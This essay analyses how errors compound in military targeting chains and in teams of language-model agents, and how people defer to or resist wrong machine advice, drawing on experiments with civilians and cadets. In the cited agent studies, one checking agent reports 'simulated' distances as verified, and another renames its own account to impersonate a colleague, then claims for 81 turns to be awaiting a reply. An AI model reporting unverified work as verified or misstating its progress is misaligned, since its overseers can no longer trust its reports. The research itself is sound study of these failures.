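The formula gives the share of runs that contain an error, not the share of strikes that hit the wrong target. A misspelt street name may change nothing, while one wrong digit in a coordinate can kill people. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that steps fail independently. Suppose all 20 steps rely on a single record, which is wrong 2% of the time, and nothing else goes wrong. Only 2% of runs then contain an error, but in those runs all 20 steps are wrong. The average is still 0.4 errors per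 run, the same as when each step fails independently 2% of the time. Fewer runs go wrong with the shared record, but those that do contain no correct step that could reveal the mistake.

An early error can also make later ones more likely. Wang and colleagues cite records of a coding agent built on GPT-4, an older model. Its attempts at an edit eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Hard tasks may explain part of that gap, since they make both the first failure and later ones more likely. Sinha and others, also cited by Wang and colleagues, provide better evidence. They inserted wrong answers into a model's history, and its later accuracy fell.

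Recovery can offset the growth of errors. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which a run can be clean, contaminated or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing irreversibly. If contaminated runs never recover, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If they have a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% survive. The numbers are invented, but the model shows why a long chain of imperfect steps can work tolerably well if someone catches errors before they do lasting damage, which in a kill chain means before the weapon lands.

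### Why a second opinion may add little

A check that sounds accurate can still approve mostly wrong targets if real targets are rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 sites are military and 9,900 are civilian, and that a classifier (software that sorts things into categories) is right 95% of the time on each kind. It flags 95 military sites, but it also flags 5% of the civilian sites, or 495. Only 95 of its 590 flags, or 16%, are correct.

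A human reviewer of equal skill then examines the 590 flags. If her errors are independent of the classifier's, she confirms 95% of the flagged military sites, about 90, and wrongly confirms 5% of the 495 civilian ones, about 25. The share of approved sites that are military rises to 78%. She also rejects about five military sites and never sees the five the classifier missed.

Suppose the reviewer instead copies the machine in 80% of cases, perhaps because she trusts it or has no time, and judges the rest independently. She approves 94 military sites and 401 civilian ones. Her review raises the military share of the list only from 16% to 19%.

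A reviewer can produce a similar result without copying anything. Say 100 of the 495 false flags come from an out-of-date register of military buildings, and the reviewer consults the same register. She judges every site carefully but approves all 100 because the register still lists them as military. This is a common-cause error, in which one fault, such as an outdated record, makes several apparently separate checks fail at once.

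| Review of the 590 flagged sites | Military sites approved | Civilian sites approved | Share of approved sites that are military |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| Independent reviewer | 90 | 25 | 78% |
| Reviewer who copies in 80% of cases | 94 | 401 | 19% |
| Careful reviewer, with 100 false flags from a shared register | 90 | 120 | 43% |

Adding reviewers does not solve this problem if they all consult the same stale register. A second independent reviewer would raise the 78% to about 99%, but if both reviewers use the stale register, the second would raise the 43% to only 46%, because the 100 sites pass every review. A new image of the buildings would help more than another reviewer who uses the register.

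In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured a similar effect in teams of language-model agents. The teams answered questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia documents. The researchers tested six team arrangements, including a simple sequence, parallel voting and debate, with three Qwen models of different sizes. They ran each question with and without a planted error, which they put either in the input that all the agents shared or in one agent's input only.

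Average accuracy across the six arrangements fell by roughly 2 to 4 percentage points, depending on the model, when one agent received a factual error, and by 16 to 27 points when all of them did. The drop was larger partly because more agents saw the error. But this is also how a common-cause error causes harm, since the agents who might have objected have read the same false statement.

The largest model gave the most accurate answers without planted errors, but its teams' accuracy still fell by 21 to 33 points when all members shared a false input, so better models were not necessarily safer. The size of the drop also depended on how the team was arranged. With Qwen2.5-14B, the oldest of the three models, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% when the agents were connected in a mesh, but only from 34% to 28% when the team used rounds of feedback.

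### When one wrong agent misleads several others

In a simple chain, an error moves forward one step at a time, but in a network, one wrong agent can mislead several others, each of which can mislead more. The error tends to grow if each wrong agent misleads more than one other on average, and to die out if the average is below one.

Suppose an analyst wrongly reports a launcher to five colleagues, and each has a 30% chance of believing the report and forwarding it to five more people. Each person who passes on the error then misleads 1.5 others on average. In the fourth round of forwarding, about five more people are misled on average, bringing the total to about 13, including the analyst. If better checking cuts the chance of belief to 15%, each person misleads only 0.75 others on average, and the total stays below four on average, no matter how many rounds follow. Even at 30%, there is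 a 17% chance that none of the first five colleagues believes the report, so the error spreads no further.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, built a model of this process for language-model agents. It follows one false claim through a network in rounds:

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏(1 − βsⱼ(t))]

Here sᵢ(t) is the probability that agent i accepts the claim in round t. The first part of the equation covers agents that continue to accept the claim, where δ is the probability that an agent drops it before the next round. The second part covers agents that newly accept it, where β is the probability that a message from an agent that accepts the claim persuades the recipient. The product over all the agents that send messages to agent i is the probability that none of them persuades it. For example, if two senders accept the claim and β is 0.5, both fail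 with probability 0.25, so the recipient accepts the claim with probability 0.75.

While few agents accept the claim, it spreads if

βρ > δ

The spectral radius, ρ, measures how strongly the network's connections multiply a message. If every agent writes to four others, ρ is 4. Each agent that accepts the claim then persuades about 4β others per round and keeps accepting it for about 1/δ rounds, so it persuades about 4β/δ others in total. The condition requires this total to exceed 1, which is the same threshold as before.

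Xie and colleagues planted a single false claim and counted an agent as having accepted it if its output repeated or relied on the claim without rejecting it. In groups organised around a central hub, every agent ended up accepting the claim. The share was 92% in layered groups and 82% in layered groups with sideways links. Agents in decentralised groups were the least likely to accept the claim from a single message (β was 0.37, against 0.92 in the layered groups), but they received it repeatedly and 98% ended up accepting it.

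The threshold is of limited practical use because the fitted values of δ were close to zero, meaning that agents that had accepted the claim almost never dropped it. In the decentralised groups δ was 0.025, so any ρ above about 0.07 would have been enough for the claim to spread. The threshold also doesn't account for chains where messages run only one way, a case that matters for kill chains. There ρ is zero, so the condition never predicts growth, even though an error can pass from the first agent to the last. The model's curves closely matched the observed ones, but the researchers had fitted β and δ to those observations, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be.

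### What the amplification figures measure

An error amplification factor is the error rate of a group of linked agents divided by that of a single agent on the same task. A factor of 2 means the group fails twice as often. The figures 17.2 and 4.4, which often appear in discussions of how errors grow in agent teams, are not ratios of error rates. They come from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025).

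Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team. Independent agents worked alone, and the system joined their answers without comparing them. Decentralised agents debated each other. Centralised agents reported to a coordinator that checked their work, and hybrid teams had both a coordinator and direct messages between agents. The researchers tested 260 combinations of team, task set and model, with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The tasks included financial analysis, web research, office work, software repair and planning in the game Minecraft. Every arrangement had the same amount of text to reason with, on average.

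The paper defines two factors. One is the ratio of error rates, which Kim and colleagues put at about 1.1 to 1.3. The other, the "trace-level" factor, is an estimate of how much extra computing work coordination failures cause, based on the text that agents generate during a run. The trace-level factor is 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised teams. The ratio of error rates could not be 17.2 here, because the single agent already failed on 53% of tasks.

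| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Error amplification factor, calculated from the completion rates | Trace-level factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

On the ordinary measure, three of the four kinds of team failed about as often as a single agent, and independent teams failed 18% more often. The independent teams' result shows what happens when the system combines answers that nobody has compared. It is not evidence that errors spread between agents, because independent agents exchange no messages. The trace-level factor had no significant effect on success once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams, such as efficiency.

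Results varied widely between tasks. On financial analysis, centralised teams scored 81% higher than the single agent in relative terms, because different agents could study company filings, news and operations at the same time. On the Minecraft planning tasks, every kind of team did worse than the single agent, by 39% to 70%. To craft an item, a single agent could look up the recipe, place the ingredients and finish. A centralised team unnecessarily assigned the lookup and an inventory check to separate agents, and used up its text budget on messages. Searching thousands of images for launchers resembles the financial task, since many agents can search at once. The later steps of a kill chain are more like the planning task, because each depends on the one before.

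Coordinators caught some errors. A single agent failed to use information it already had in 16% to 25% of cases, compared with 8% for centralised teams. But additional connections also created new kinds of failure. Misunderstood messages and conflicting assignments affected 12% of cases in hybrid teams, compared with 2% in centralised ones.

### What handoffs lose and what they correct

Information can also disappear as it passes between agents. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) examined 550 cases where an AI research agent's web search returned exactly one result. The agent mentioned or used that result in its next turn 57% of the time. The paper also studied 1,012 recorded runs of agent teams and estimated that about one in sixteen instructions between agents led to work that missed the point. If these misunderstandings were independent, a run with ten such instructions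 would have a 47% chance of at least one.

From these two rates, He calculates that a team with two levels of agents keeps about 54% of the findings that a single agent would keep, and a team with three levels about 29%. These figures probably overstate the harm, because an agent that ignores a useless search result is working properly, and a misunderstood instruction may still produce something of value. Most of the evidence for the one-in-sixteen rate comes from a single agent framework. The calculation also covers only whole findings, so it doesn't measure how often a word such as "possible" is lost. The losses can also be useful, because a false statement in a subordinate agent's temporary working memory may disappear with the rest of that memory.

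Some faults damage the message itself, and an agent that receives half a message may take it for the whole. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when part of a message is lost or changed on the way. In 3,780 runs that traced faults to their visible effects, the same technical fault could look different to different agents, and different faults could look the same.

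According to Wang and colleagues, who summarise the larger experiment of 29,000 runs, 21% of the failures gave no immediate sign of a problem. When messages were faulty, teams with a flat structure still completed 53% of tasks, while teams arranged in a sequence or a hierarchy completed about 3% because they had no second route for the evidence.

Hierarchies did better in an experiment with a different fault. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, inserted mistakes into the agents' answers, using six systems and four kinds of task. Performance fell by 5.5% in teams where one agent directed two others that also exchanged messages with each other, compared with 10.5% and 23.7% in the other two structures. When the researchers let agents challenge each other's work and added an inspector to review messages, the teams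 recovered from up to 96.4% of the faulty agents' errors.

The two results are compatible because they concern different faults. A team needs another route to the same evidence if a message is lost, and someone to compare an answer with other work if the answer is false. A headquarters faces both faults, so an organisational structure that protects it against one may leave it exposed to the other.

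Whether an error shrinks along the chain also depends on the individual agents. Yu and colleagues measured how much each agent's output changed when an error altered its input. In a simplified version of their method, if each agent passes on half the change it receives, three agents in a row pass on an eighth of the original change. If each passes on 1.2 times the change, three pass on about 1.7 times the original. When an error reaches the same agent by several routes, the effects add up.

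The researchers combined these measurements along the actual message routes and predicted fairly well which conditions would change the final answer most. The average rank correlation between prediction and result was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect ordering, compared with 0.47 for a method that ignored the routes. The predictions were less accurate about the size of the changes than about their order, and a large change in an answer is not always a failure. Still, the result suggests that testers can learn something about a whole team by measuring its members one at a time.

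### Evidence that nobody uses

An error can persist even after evidence against it appears. Wang and colleagues analysed 95 failed runs of six agent systems, mostly on web questions. The error that led to failure entered early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 68 of the 95 runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 they never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. In one such case, a checking agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms at those distances as verified.

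Some agent or tool raised a warning in 29 runs, but none of the responses in the sample fully removed the false belief. The agents usually changed their next action but kept the assumption that had caused the problem. Restarting from just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs, but in 56 the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the stopping rule, so a restarted agent would have repeated it.

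Wang and colleagues illustrate the pattern with a run from a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Waiting would have been sensible if Alex had received the question. Every later turn relied on the false belief that this had happened, and the agent never checked it.

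An AI model, Claude, read and classified the 95 runs, and no human checked how reliably it did so. In 59% of the runs that allowed a comparison, it placed the start of the error within one step of an earlier human label, although the two labels were defined slightly differently. Because all 95 runs failed, they cannot show how often agents notice an error and correct it in time.

The same limit applies to *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026), which studied 3,211 failed group runs on tasks that included medical questions, coding and finance. It found that failures to correct errors and premature agreement mattered more than isolated mistakes in the first round. Many problems began only after the agents had seen each other's answers, and groups sometimes suppressed a correct answer that only a minority held. In those cases, discussion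 removed the independence that made the extra opinions useful.

### From civilian tasks to a headquarters

The percentages from these experiments cannot be used as estimates for a targeting staff. The tasks were civilian, and language models did the work that officers and analysts would share in a headquarters. The 95 runs that Wang and colleagues examined included no human participants, so they cannot show how often an officer would notice or ignore a contradiction. Many of the models are also older than those now in service.

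A headquarters has some advantages over the teams of agents in experiments. An officer can telephone a unit that has seen the site, or ask for a new picture, while the agents may have only the documents the researchers gave them. People with different training may also make different mistakes, whereas each team that Yu and colleagues tested ran on a single base model. The second advantage shrinks if everyone in the headquarters works from the same database and display.

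Mistakes in military decisions can also do more harm and be harder to reverse. A wrong answer to a web question usually does little harm, and someone can withdraw it. In 92 of the 95 failed runs, no agent's action affected any shared or outside system. A targeting team that discovers its error after the strike can correct the record but cannot undo the damage.

To use the formulas for a real kill chain, a military would have to measure how often each step is wrong, how often reviewers catch the errors, and how often the reviewers and the software are wrong about the same sites. The last figure is the hardest to measure. When a reviewer rejects a site that the software flagged wrongly, there is a record of the disagreement, but when both make the same mistake, the file shows only that they agreed.

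## How people decide when a machine advises them

To measure how often people repeat a machine's mistakes, researchers have deliberately given wrong advice to students, online volunteers, radiologists and officer cadets, mostly in simulated tasks. Some groups followed useless advice in most cases. Others ignored it, and one large group of military personnel trusted a human source more than a machine.

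### What an officer must do to stop a wrong strike

Suppose the software misidentifies a fuel lorry as a missile launcher and recommends a strike. To stop it, the officer reviewing the recommendation must notice that something needs checking, judge the object independently of the software, give her judgment enough weight against the recommendation, and refuse the strike before the crew fires.

Say she notices a reason to look closer in 90% of such cases. When she looks, she finds independent evidence and reads it correctly 70% of the time. When she has read it correctly, she trusts it over the software 60% of the time, and when she trusts it, she stops the strike in time 80% of the time. The chance that all four things happen is

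0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8 ≈ 0.30

With these invented numbers, the check catches 30% of wrong nominations, although no part of it fails more than 40% of the time. If training made her trust correct evidence 90% of the time instead of 60%, the check would still catch only 45% of them.

Automation bias can weaken every part of this check. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines it as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system, which can lead people to favour its output even when other information contradicts it. Psychologists separate errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong recommendation, from errors of omission, where a person does nothing because the machine gave no alert. An officer who approves the lorry makes an error of commission. If an analyst never looks at a real launcher because the software didn't mark it, that is an error of omission,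 which is harder to study because the analyst made no visible decision.

The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is better than their own judgment. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

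A good reviewer will often agree with software that is right 95% of the time, so frequent agreement alone is not a sign of bias. It is more useful to compare how often she accepts the software's right answers with how often she accepts its wrong ones. A reviewer who approves 95% of correct nominations and 40% of wrong ones adds a great deal, while one who approves 95% of correct nominations and 93% of wrong ones adds almost nothing. The second is much like the reviewer in the earlier calculation who copied the machine in 80% of cases. Several of the experiments below report only one of these rates or combine the two.

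### Asking for evidence against a house

People can also mislead themselves with software that works correctly. Andrew Moore, a former AI adviser to US Central Command, gives the example of a user who asks a system for evidence against a particular house and receives thousands of items. This is a confirmation-seeking query, in which the user asks only for evidence that supports what they already suspect.

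Thousands of items look like a strong case, but their number means little unless an ordinary house would produce far fewer. Suppose that 5% of the houses in a district have a military use. Suppose also that the query returns at least a thousand items for 95% of the military houses and for 80% of the others, because the district is under heavy surveillance and the records mention nearly everyone. The probability that a house with a thousand items is military is then

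(0.05 × 0.95) ÷ (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.80) ≈ 0.06

The search has raised the probability from 5% to about 6%. The user could find this out by running the same query on a house he knows is civilian, or by asking for evidence that families live in the suspect house.

Automation bias is a poor description of this mistake, since the software may have answered the question accurately. War on the Rocks similarly distinguishes automation bias from the "triage trap" mentioned earlier. Someone with automation bias gives too much weight to an option on the screen, but in the triage trap the better option never appears there. Doubting the displayed building will not reveal another one that the filter removed. In Moore's example, the user set the filter himself by choosing the question.

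The targeting experiments gave participants a finished recommendation and did not let them search for evidence, so the results can't show how often people query a machine to confirm what they already believe.

### Civilians who received wrong advice

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested civilians in a simulated drone mission. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each. A tick or a tilde on each one marked the people in it as enemies or civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to say which mark it had shown.

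A robot then agreed with the participants' answers in half the rounds and disagreed in the rest, whether or not the answers were right. The participants answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. The researchers had shown them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike to make them take the task seriously.

The first experiment used 135 university students. In rounds where the robot disagreed with them, they reversed their identification 58.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. In the same kind of rounds in the second experiment, 423 American adults online reversed 67.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. Participants almost never changed their answer when the robot agreed, so the students' accuracy over all rounds would have been roughly 63%.

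Participants had some reason to defer to the robot. They had to remember images they could no longer see, and they never learned whether they or the robot had been right. The online group rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Under the four-part check, participants had formed their own view but could not check it again. An officer who can order a new picture is in a better position, but one who sees a drone feed only briefly may not be.

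When the robot happened to agree with participants, they also became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, although its agreement carried no information. The robot's appearance made little difference. A machine that displayed its opinion in a text box changed 65% of answers, and a talking humanoid changed about 68%. Participants were less willing to change an answer from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian, which gives some hope that people resist bad advice to kill more strongly than bad advice to hold fire. Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble real military procedures, and they call for tests on soldiers.

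Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked whether knowing about AI protects people from automation bias. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant completed ten rounds, deciding in each whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, with seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden image. In most rounds they then received advice, labelled as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The adviser was described as extensively tested in some rounds and as still being tested in others.

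Horowitz and Kahn gave each person a single score for their knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. People with the lowest scores switched to the AI's answer 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% for people with somewhat higher scores and fell to 16% for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand.

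The curve counts every switch, whether the advice was right or wrong, which weakens it as evidence about bias. People with the most AI background may have rejected more bad advice, more good advice, or both. The sample also included few real experts, since only 25 participants answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly.

In a 2026 University of Pennsylvania study of reasoning rather than images, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave gave 1,372 civilians problems whose obvious answer is wrong. Participants could consult an AI assistant, which the researchers had secretly set to answer some problems correctly and others incorrectly. They consulted it on more than half the problems. In the first experiment, they were about 25 percentage points more accurate than people working alone if the AI was right, and about 15 points less accurate if it was wrong. Using the AI also made people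 more confident, even after errors.

Shaw and Nave then added a time limit in one experiment, and payment for correct answers with feedback in another. Both changed how well people did overall, but wrong AI answers still lowered accuracy. With a time limit, a correct AI made up for some of the accuracy that people lost by hurrying. An army under time pressure would therefore see benefits from good software, which could make its staff less likely to question it when it fails. Unlike Holbrook's students, the participants could have checked the AI's answers by thinking longer and solving the problems themselves.

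Professional experience only partly protects people from bad machine advice. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with an AI assistant that researchers had set to be wrong on some scans. On those scans, the accuracy of less experienced radiologists fell from about 80% to 22%, and that of very experienced ones from nearly 80% to 45%. The Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* recounts an aviation experiment in which flight crews with wrong automated cues made more mistakes than crews with a paper checklist, and talked less among themselves before acting. The drop in conversation matters for a headquarters because talking is one way colleagues discover that they disagree.

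### Cadets and soldiers

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the aircraft experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated civilians aged 25 or under from the earlier survey. On the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all rounds with an AI adviser, and civilians did so in 9.0%. In the rounds where the AI was wrong, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

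The paper also reports algorithm aversion in about 45% of rounds for both groups, but this figure probably overstates how often cadets refused good advice. Each cadet played five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions used an AI adviser, so 236 cadets should have produced about 524 rounds with AI advice. The paper counts 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer, although the text describes a narrower selection. If so, a cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and kept her answer would count as averse to algorithms. Kahn and colleagues caution that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

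The same feature may understate the cadets' advantage in handling wrong advice. Someone whose first answer is already wrong has nothing to change when the AI makes the same mistake. Civilians got 52% of the practice rounds right and cadets 77%, so wrong advice would have contradicted the civilians less often and given them fewer chances to switch from a right answer to a wrong one.

It is unclear whether West Point's training caused the difference. The researchers questioned the civilians in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets three years later. The cadets were also volunteers from a selective academy. Horowitz told Defense One that their training is "probably not representative of the average military right now" (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026). An experiment that trained some cadets and not others would be better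 evidence.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5%) than when it was described as still in testing (4.6%). It made little difference whether the adviser was a person or an AI. The researchers interpret the effect of testing as justified confidence, because officers should care about test results. In the experiment, however, the advice was right or wrong at random under both descriptions, so the cadets were responding to a claim unrelated to the adviser's actual reliability. An officer would make the same mistake by trusting software that a supplier described as thoroughly tested but had tested in a different country or on different targets.

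Australian officer cadets behaved differently again. In August and September 2024, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 cadets short films of a stranger approaching a friendly soldier (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). The cadets controlled a remote gun and could shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some films had labels imitating the output of object-recognition software, and some of those labels were wrong.

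Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to the cadets' decisions. The cadets seem to have trusted their own eyes, sometimes mistakenly. In one set of films, they made the right decision much less often when the stranger carried a camera than when he carried a rifle. A correct label should help a cadet who mistakes a camera for a rifle.

Dobos and colleagues had told the cadets that the labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore them altogether. The sample was also so small that the study could have missed a moderate effect. The comparison with Holbrook's study is still useful, because the cadets could watch the scene for about 20 seconds and made little use of the machine, while Holbrook's participants had to remember a glimpse and relied heavily on the machine.

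*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, is the largest military study so far, with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a close copy of a real decision support system for targeting and ran two experiments with it. They found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

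*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The gap disappeared when the researchers supplied more detailed information. Shereshevsky notes that this is a single study with clear limits.

This is the best evidence against the assumption that soldiers will defer to a machine because it is a machine. But it measures willingness to approve, and a lower approval rate is an improvement only if the extra refusals are of bad targets. People could also trust software less than a colleague and still check the recommendations of both too little. The participants knew they were in a study, and an officer with dozens of target nominations to review may behave differently.

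| Experiment | Participants | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | 558 civilians | Before and after a robot's random disagreement | Accuracy fell from 72% to 54% and from 65% to 41% |
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 civilians | Low, middling and high AI background | 20%, 25% and 16% switched to the AI's answer |
| Shaw and Nave | 1,372 civilians | With and without an AI assistant | About 25 points better with right answers, 15 worse with wrong ones |
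| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets, 702 civilians | Cadets and civilians given wrong AI advice | 8% and 18% followed it, after adjustment |
| Dobos and colleagues | 81 cadets | Correct, incorrect or no labels | No significant difference |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 military personnel | Human or software source | More approvals for the human source, until participants had more detail |

### When a pair beats its better member

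People who check software's recommendations can correct some of its errors and still make the team less accurate than the software alone. Suppose the software makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong. An officer corrects 40 of the wrong ones but also overturns 5% of the 900 right ones, or 45. The team makes 105 errors, five more than the software alone.

In general, if the software is wrong in a share e of cases, and the person corrects a share c of its errors and spoils a share s of its right answers, the pair beats the software only when

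e × c > (1 − e) × s

If the software is wrong 10% of the time, c must be more than nine times s. If it is wrong 30% of the time, c only has to be a little more than twice s. As the software improves, the person has to be more selective to add anything.

In a 2024 meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people working with AI to each working alone. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The average loss was 0.23 standard deviations, which statisticians usually call small. Pairs tended to beat both members when the person alone was better than the AI, and to fall short of the better member when the AI was better. Losses were concentrated in tasks where people chose between given options. Results were more favourable when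 people created something, such as a text or an image, though far fewer experiments tested this.

A likely reason is that the stronger member has to recognise when the weaker one is right. An experienced analyst who knows the terrain can use a mediocre classifier for the cases she finds difficult, but a novice with an excellent classifier has little basis for deciding which of its answers to reject.

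Accuracy does not fully measure a targeting team's performance, however, because some errors are worse than others. In the example above, the officer prevented 40 errors and caused 45. If the 40 were strikes on civilians and the 45 were missed lawful targets that the force could attack the next day, most people would prefer the less accurate team. The calculation would change if some of the missed targets were launchers about to fire on a city. Most of the experiments in the meta-analysis used civilian tasks in which researchers could count all errors equally.

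Later work suggests dividing cases between people and the AI instead of having a person review all of them. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) ran an online fact-checking experiment and found that people gave AI predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated the quality of their own information. People also put in less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy in the experiment let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and gave people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction.

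This policy would be dangerous for targeting, because software that relies on an outdated record may be very confident and wrong, and no person would review the case. A fact-checking service can measure how often its confident predictions are correct and adjust the threshold, but a targeting staff can do this only if it learns the truth about enough of its past targets.

The most favourable military results come from planning. In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), in which software companies' tools and military battle managers worked on the same tactical problems. According to the Air Force's account of the third experiment, the tools produced recommendations up to 90% faster than people using ordinary methods, who took about 19 minutes. The best tool's options were viable and tactically valid 97% of the time,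 compared with 48% for the people's options. Major General Robert Claude, an officer involved in the programme, had earlier been more cautious. In September 2025 he said that the software had produced more plans far more quickly, but that not all of them were viable.

The speed advantage is so large that details of the scoring are unlikely to remove it. The quality comparison needs more care because the 97% comes from the best of several tools, while the 48% describes the human options in general. "Viable" is also a judgment, so the result depends on who scored the plans, by what criteria, and whether the scorers knew which plans came from software. The percentages don't show these details or, because they compare software with people, whether an officer who chooses among the software's options does better than the software alone.

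DASH is still a good argument for using software to suggest options. A staff that sees ten workable plans in under a minute can spend the remaining time looking for faults in them, though the experiments with wrong advice give less reason to expect that it would.

### Whether human approval is a real check

Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety researcher, told Democracy Now! that the separation between decision support systems and autonomous weapons is "pretty superficial in practice". She argues that people under the time pressure of war will approve what the software recommends without looking for other evidence. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* similarly identifies the main danger as how people use and over-rely on military AI, rather than the technology itself.

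The experiments support a narrower claim than Khlaaf's, that people defer heavily when they can't check the machine's answer and often when checking it takes effort. The Australian and Israeli results show that people don't always defer. A formal right to refuse therefore doesn't guarantee that someone will check the machine's advice, though people sometimes do exercise judgment before approving it.

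Wartime evidence is harder to interpret. Press reports on Israel's campaign in Gaza said that operators took as little as 20 seconds to approve suggestions from Lavender, a system that identified suspected militants. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, citing later reporting by the *Washington Post*, think the early accounts of such quick approvals were probably wrong. In their view, Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had agreed to accept.

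If they are right, automation bias may be the wrong explanation for some bad approvals. An officer ordered to accept any identification above a certain confidence level is following procedure. Training her to be more sceptical would not help much, because her superiors decided to tolerate errors. The same is true if procedure does not require anyone to check the underlying evidence. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that target vetting, the step in US doctrine that tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, is optional.

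Defenders of human control reply that training, time and good displays can make approval a real check. The West Point results give some support for training, subject to the doubts already described about what caused them. A little general knowledge of AI may be worse than none, if Horowitz and Kahn's curve reflects overconfidence. Practice on cases where a particular system fails would address the problem more directly than a lecture on how AI works. Experience with a system that rarely fails can make the problem worse, since earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues found more automation bias when automation was consistently accurate. Patriot missile crews faced a related problem in 2003, when their procedures favoured the automatic settings.

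More staff can relieve some of the time pressure. Suppose that a reviewer needs ten minutes to check one target independently, using a new image and the records. The Pentagon reported about 340 targets a day for the war with Iran. Checking each of them once would take about 57 hours of work a day, or about seven reviewers on eight-hour shifts. That is a small number for a large headquarters, though a force would need more if each check took an hour or required two reviewers. Extra reviewers help less with targets that appear and vanish within minutes, such as mobile launchers, because the target may move before the check is finished.

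But time helps only if people use it to look at something new. Holbrook's participants could take as long as they liked to decide, but they could not look at the photographs again. They had also committed to an answer before the robot spoke, a precaution that designers often recommend, and most of them still deferred to it when it disagreed. Recording an independent view first makes a disagreement visible, but the reviewer also needs evidence to settle it.

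Better displays have the strongest support from a military sample, because more detailed information removed the Israeli participants' reluctance to trust the software. According to the abstract of *Black Box Warfare*, explanations also promoted more thoughtful evaluation. But an explanation that raises approval of good recommendations can also raise approval of bad ones. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding, particularly among people who know little about AI. Showing an officer the date of the last image, or the evidence against the identification, gives them a reason to stop, while a persuasive paragraph about why the software chose the target may make them less likely to stop.

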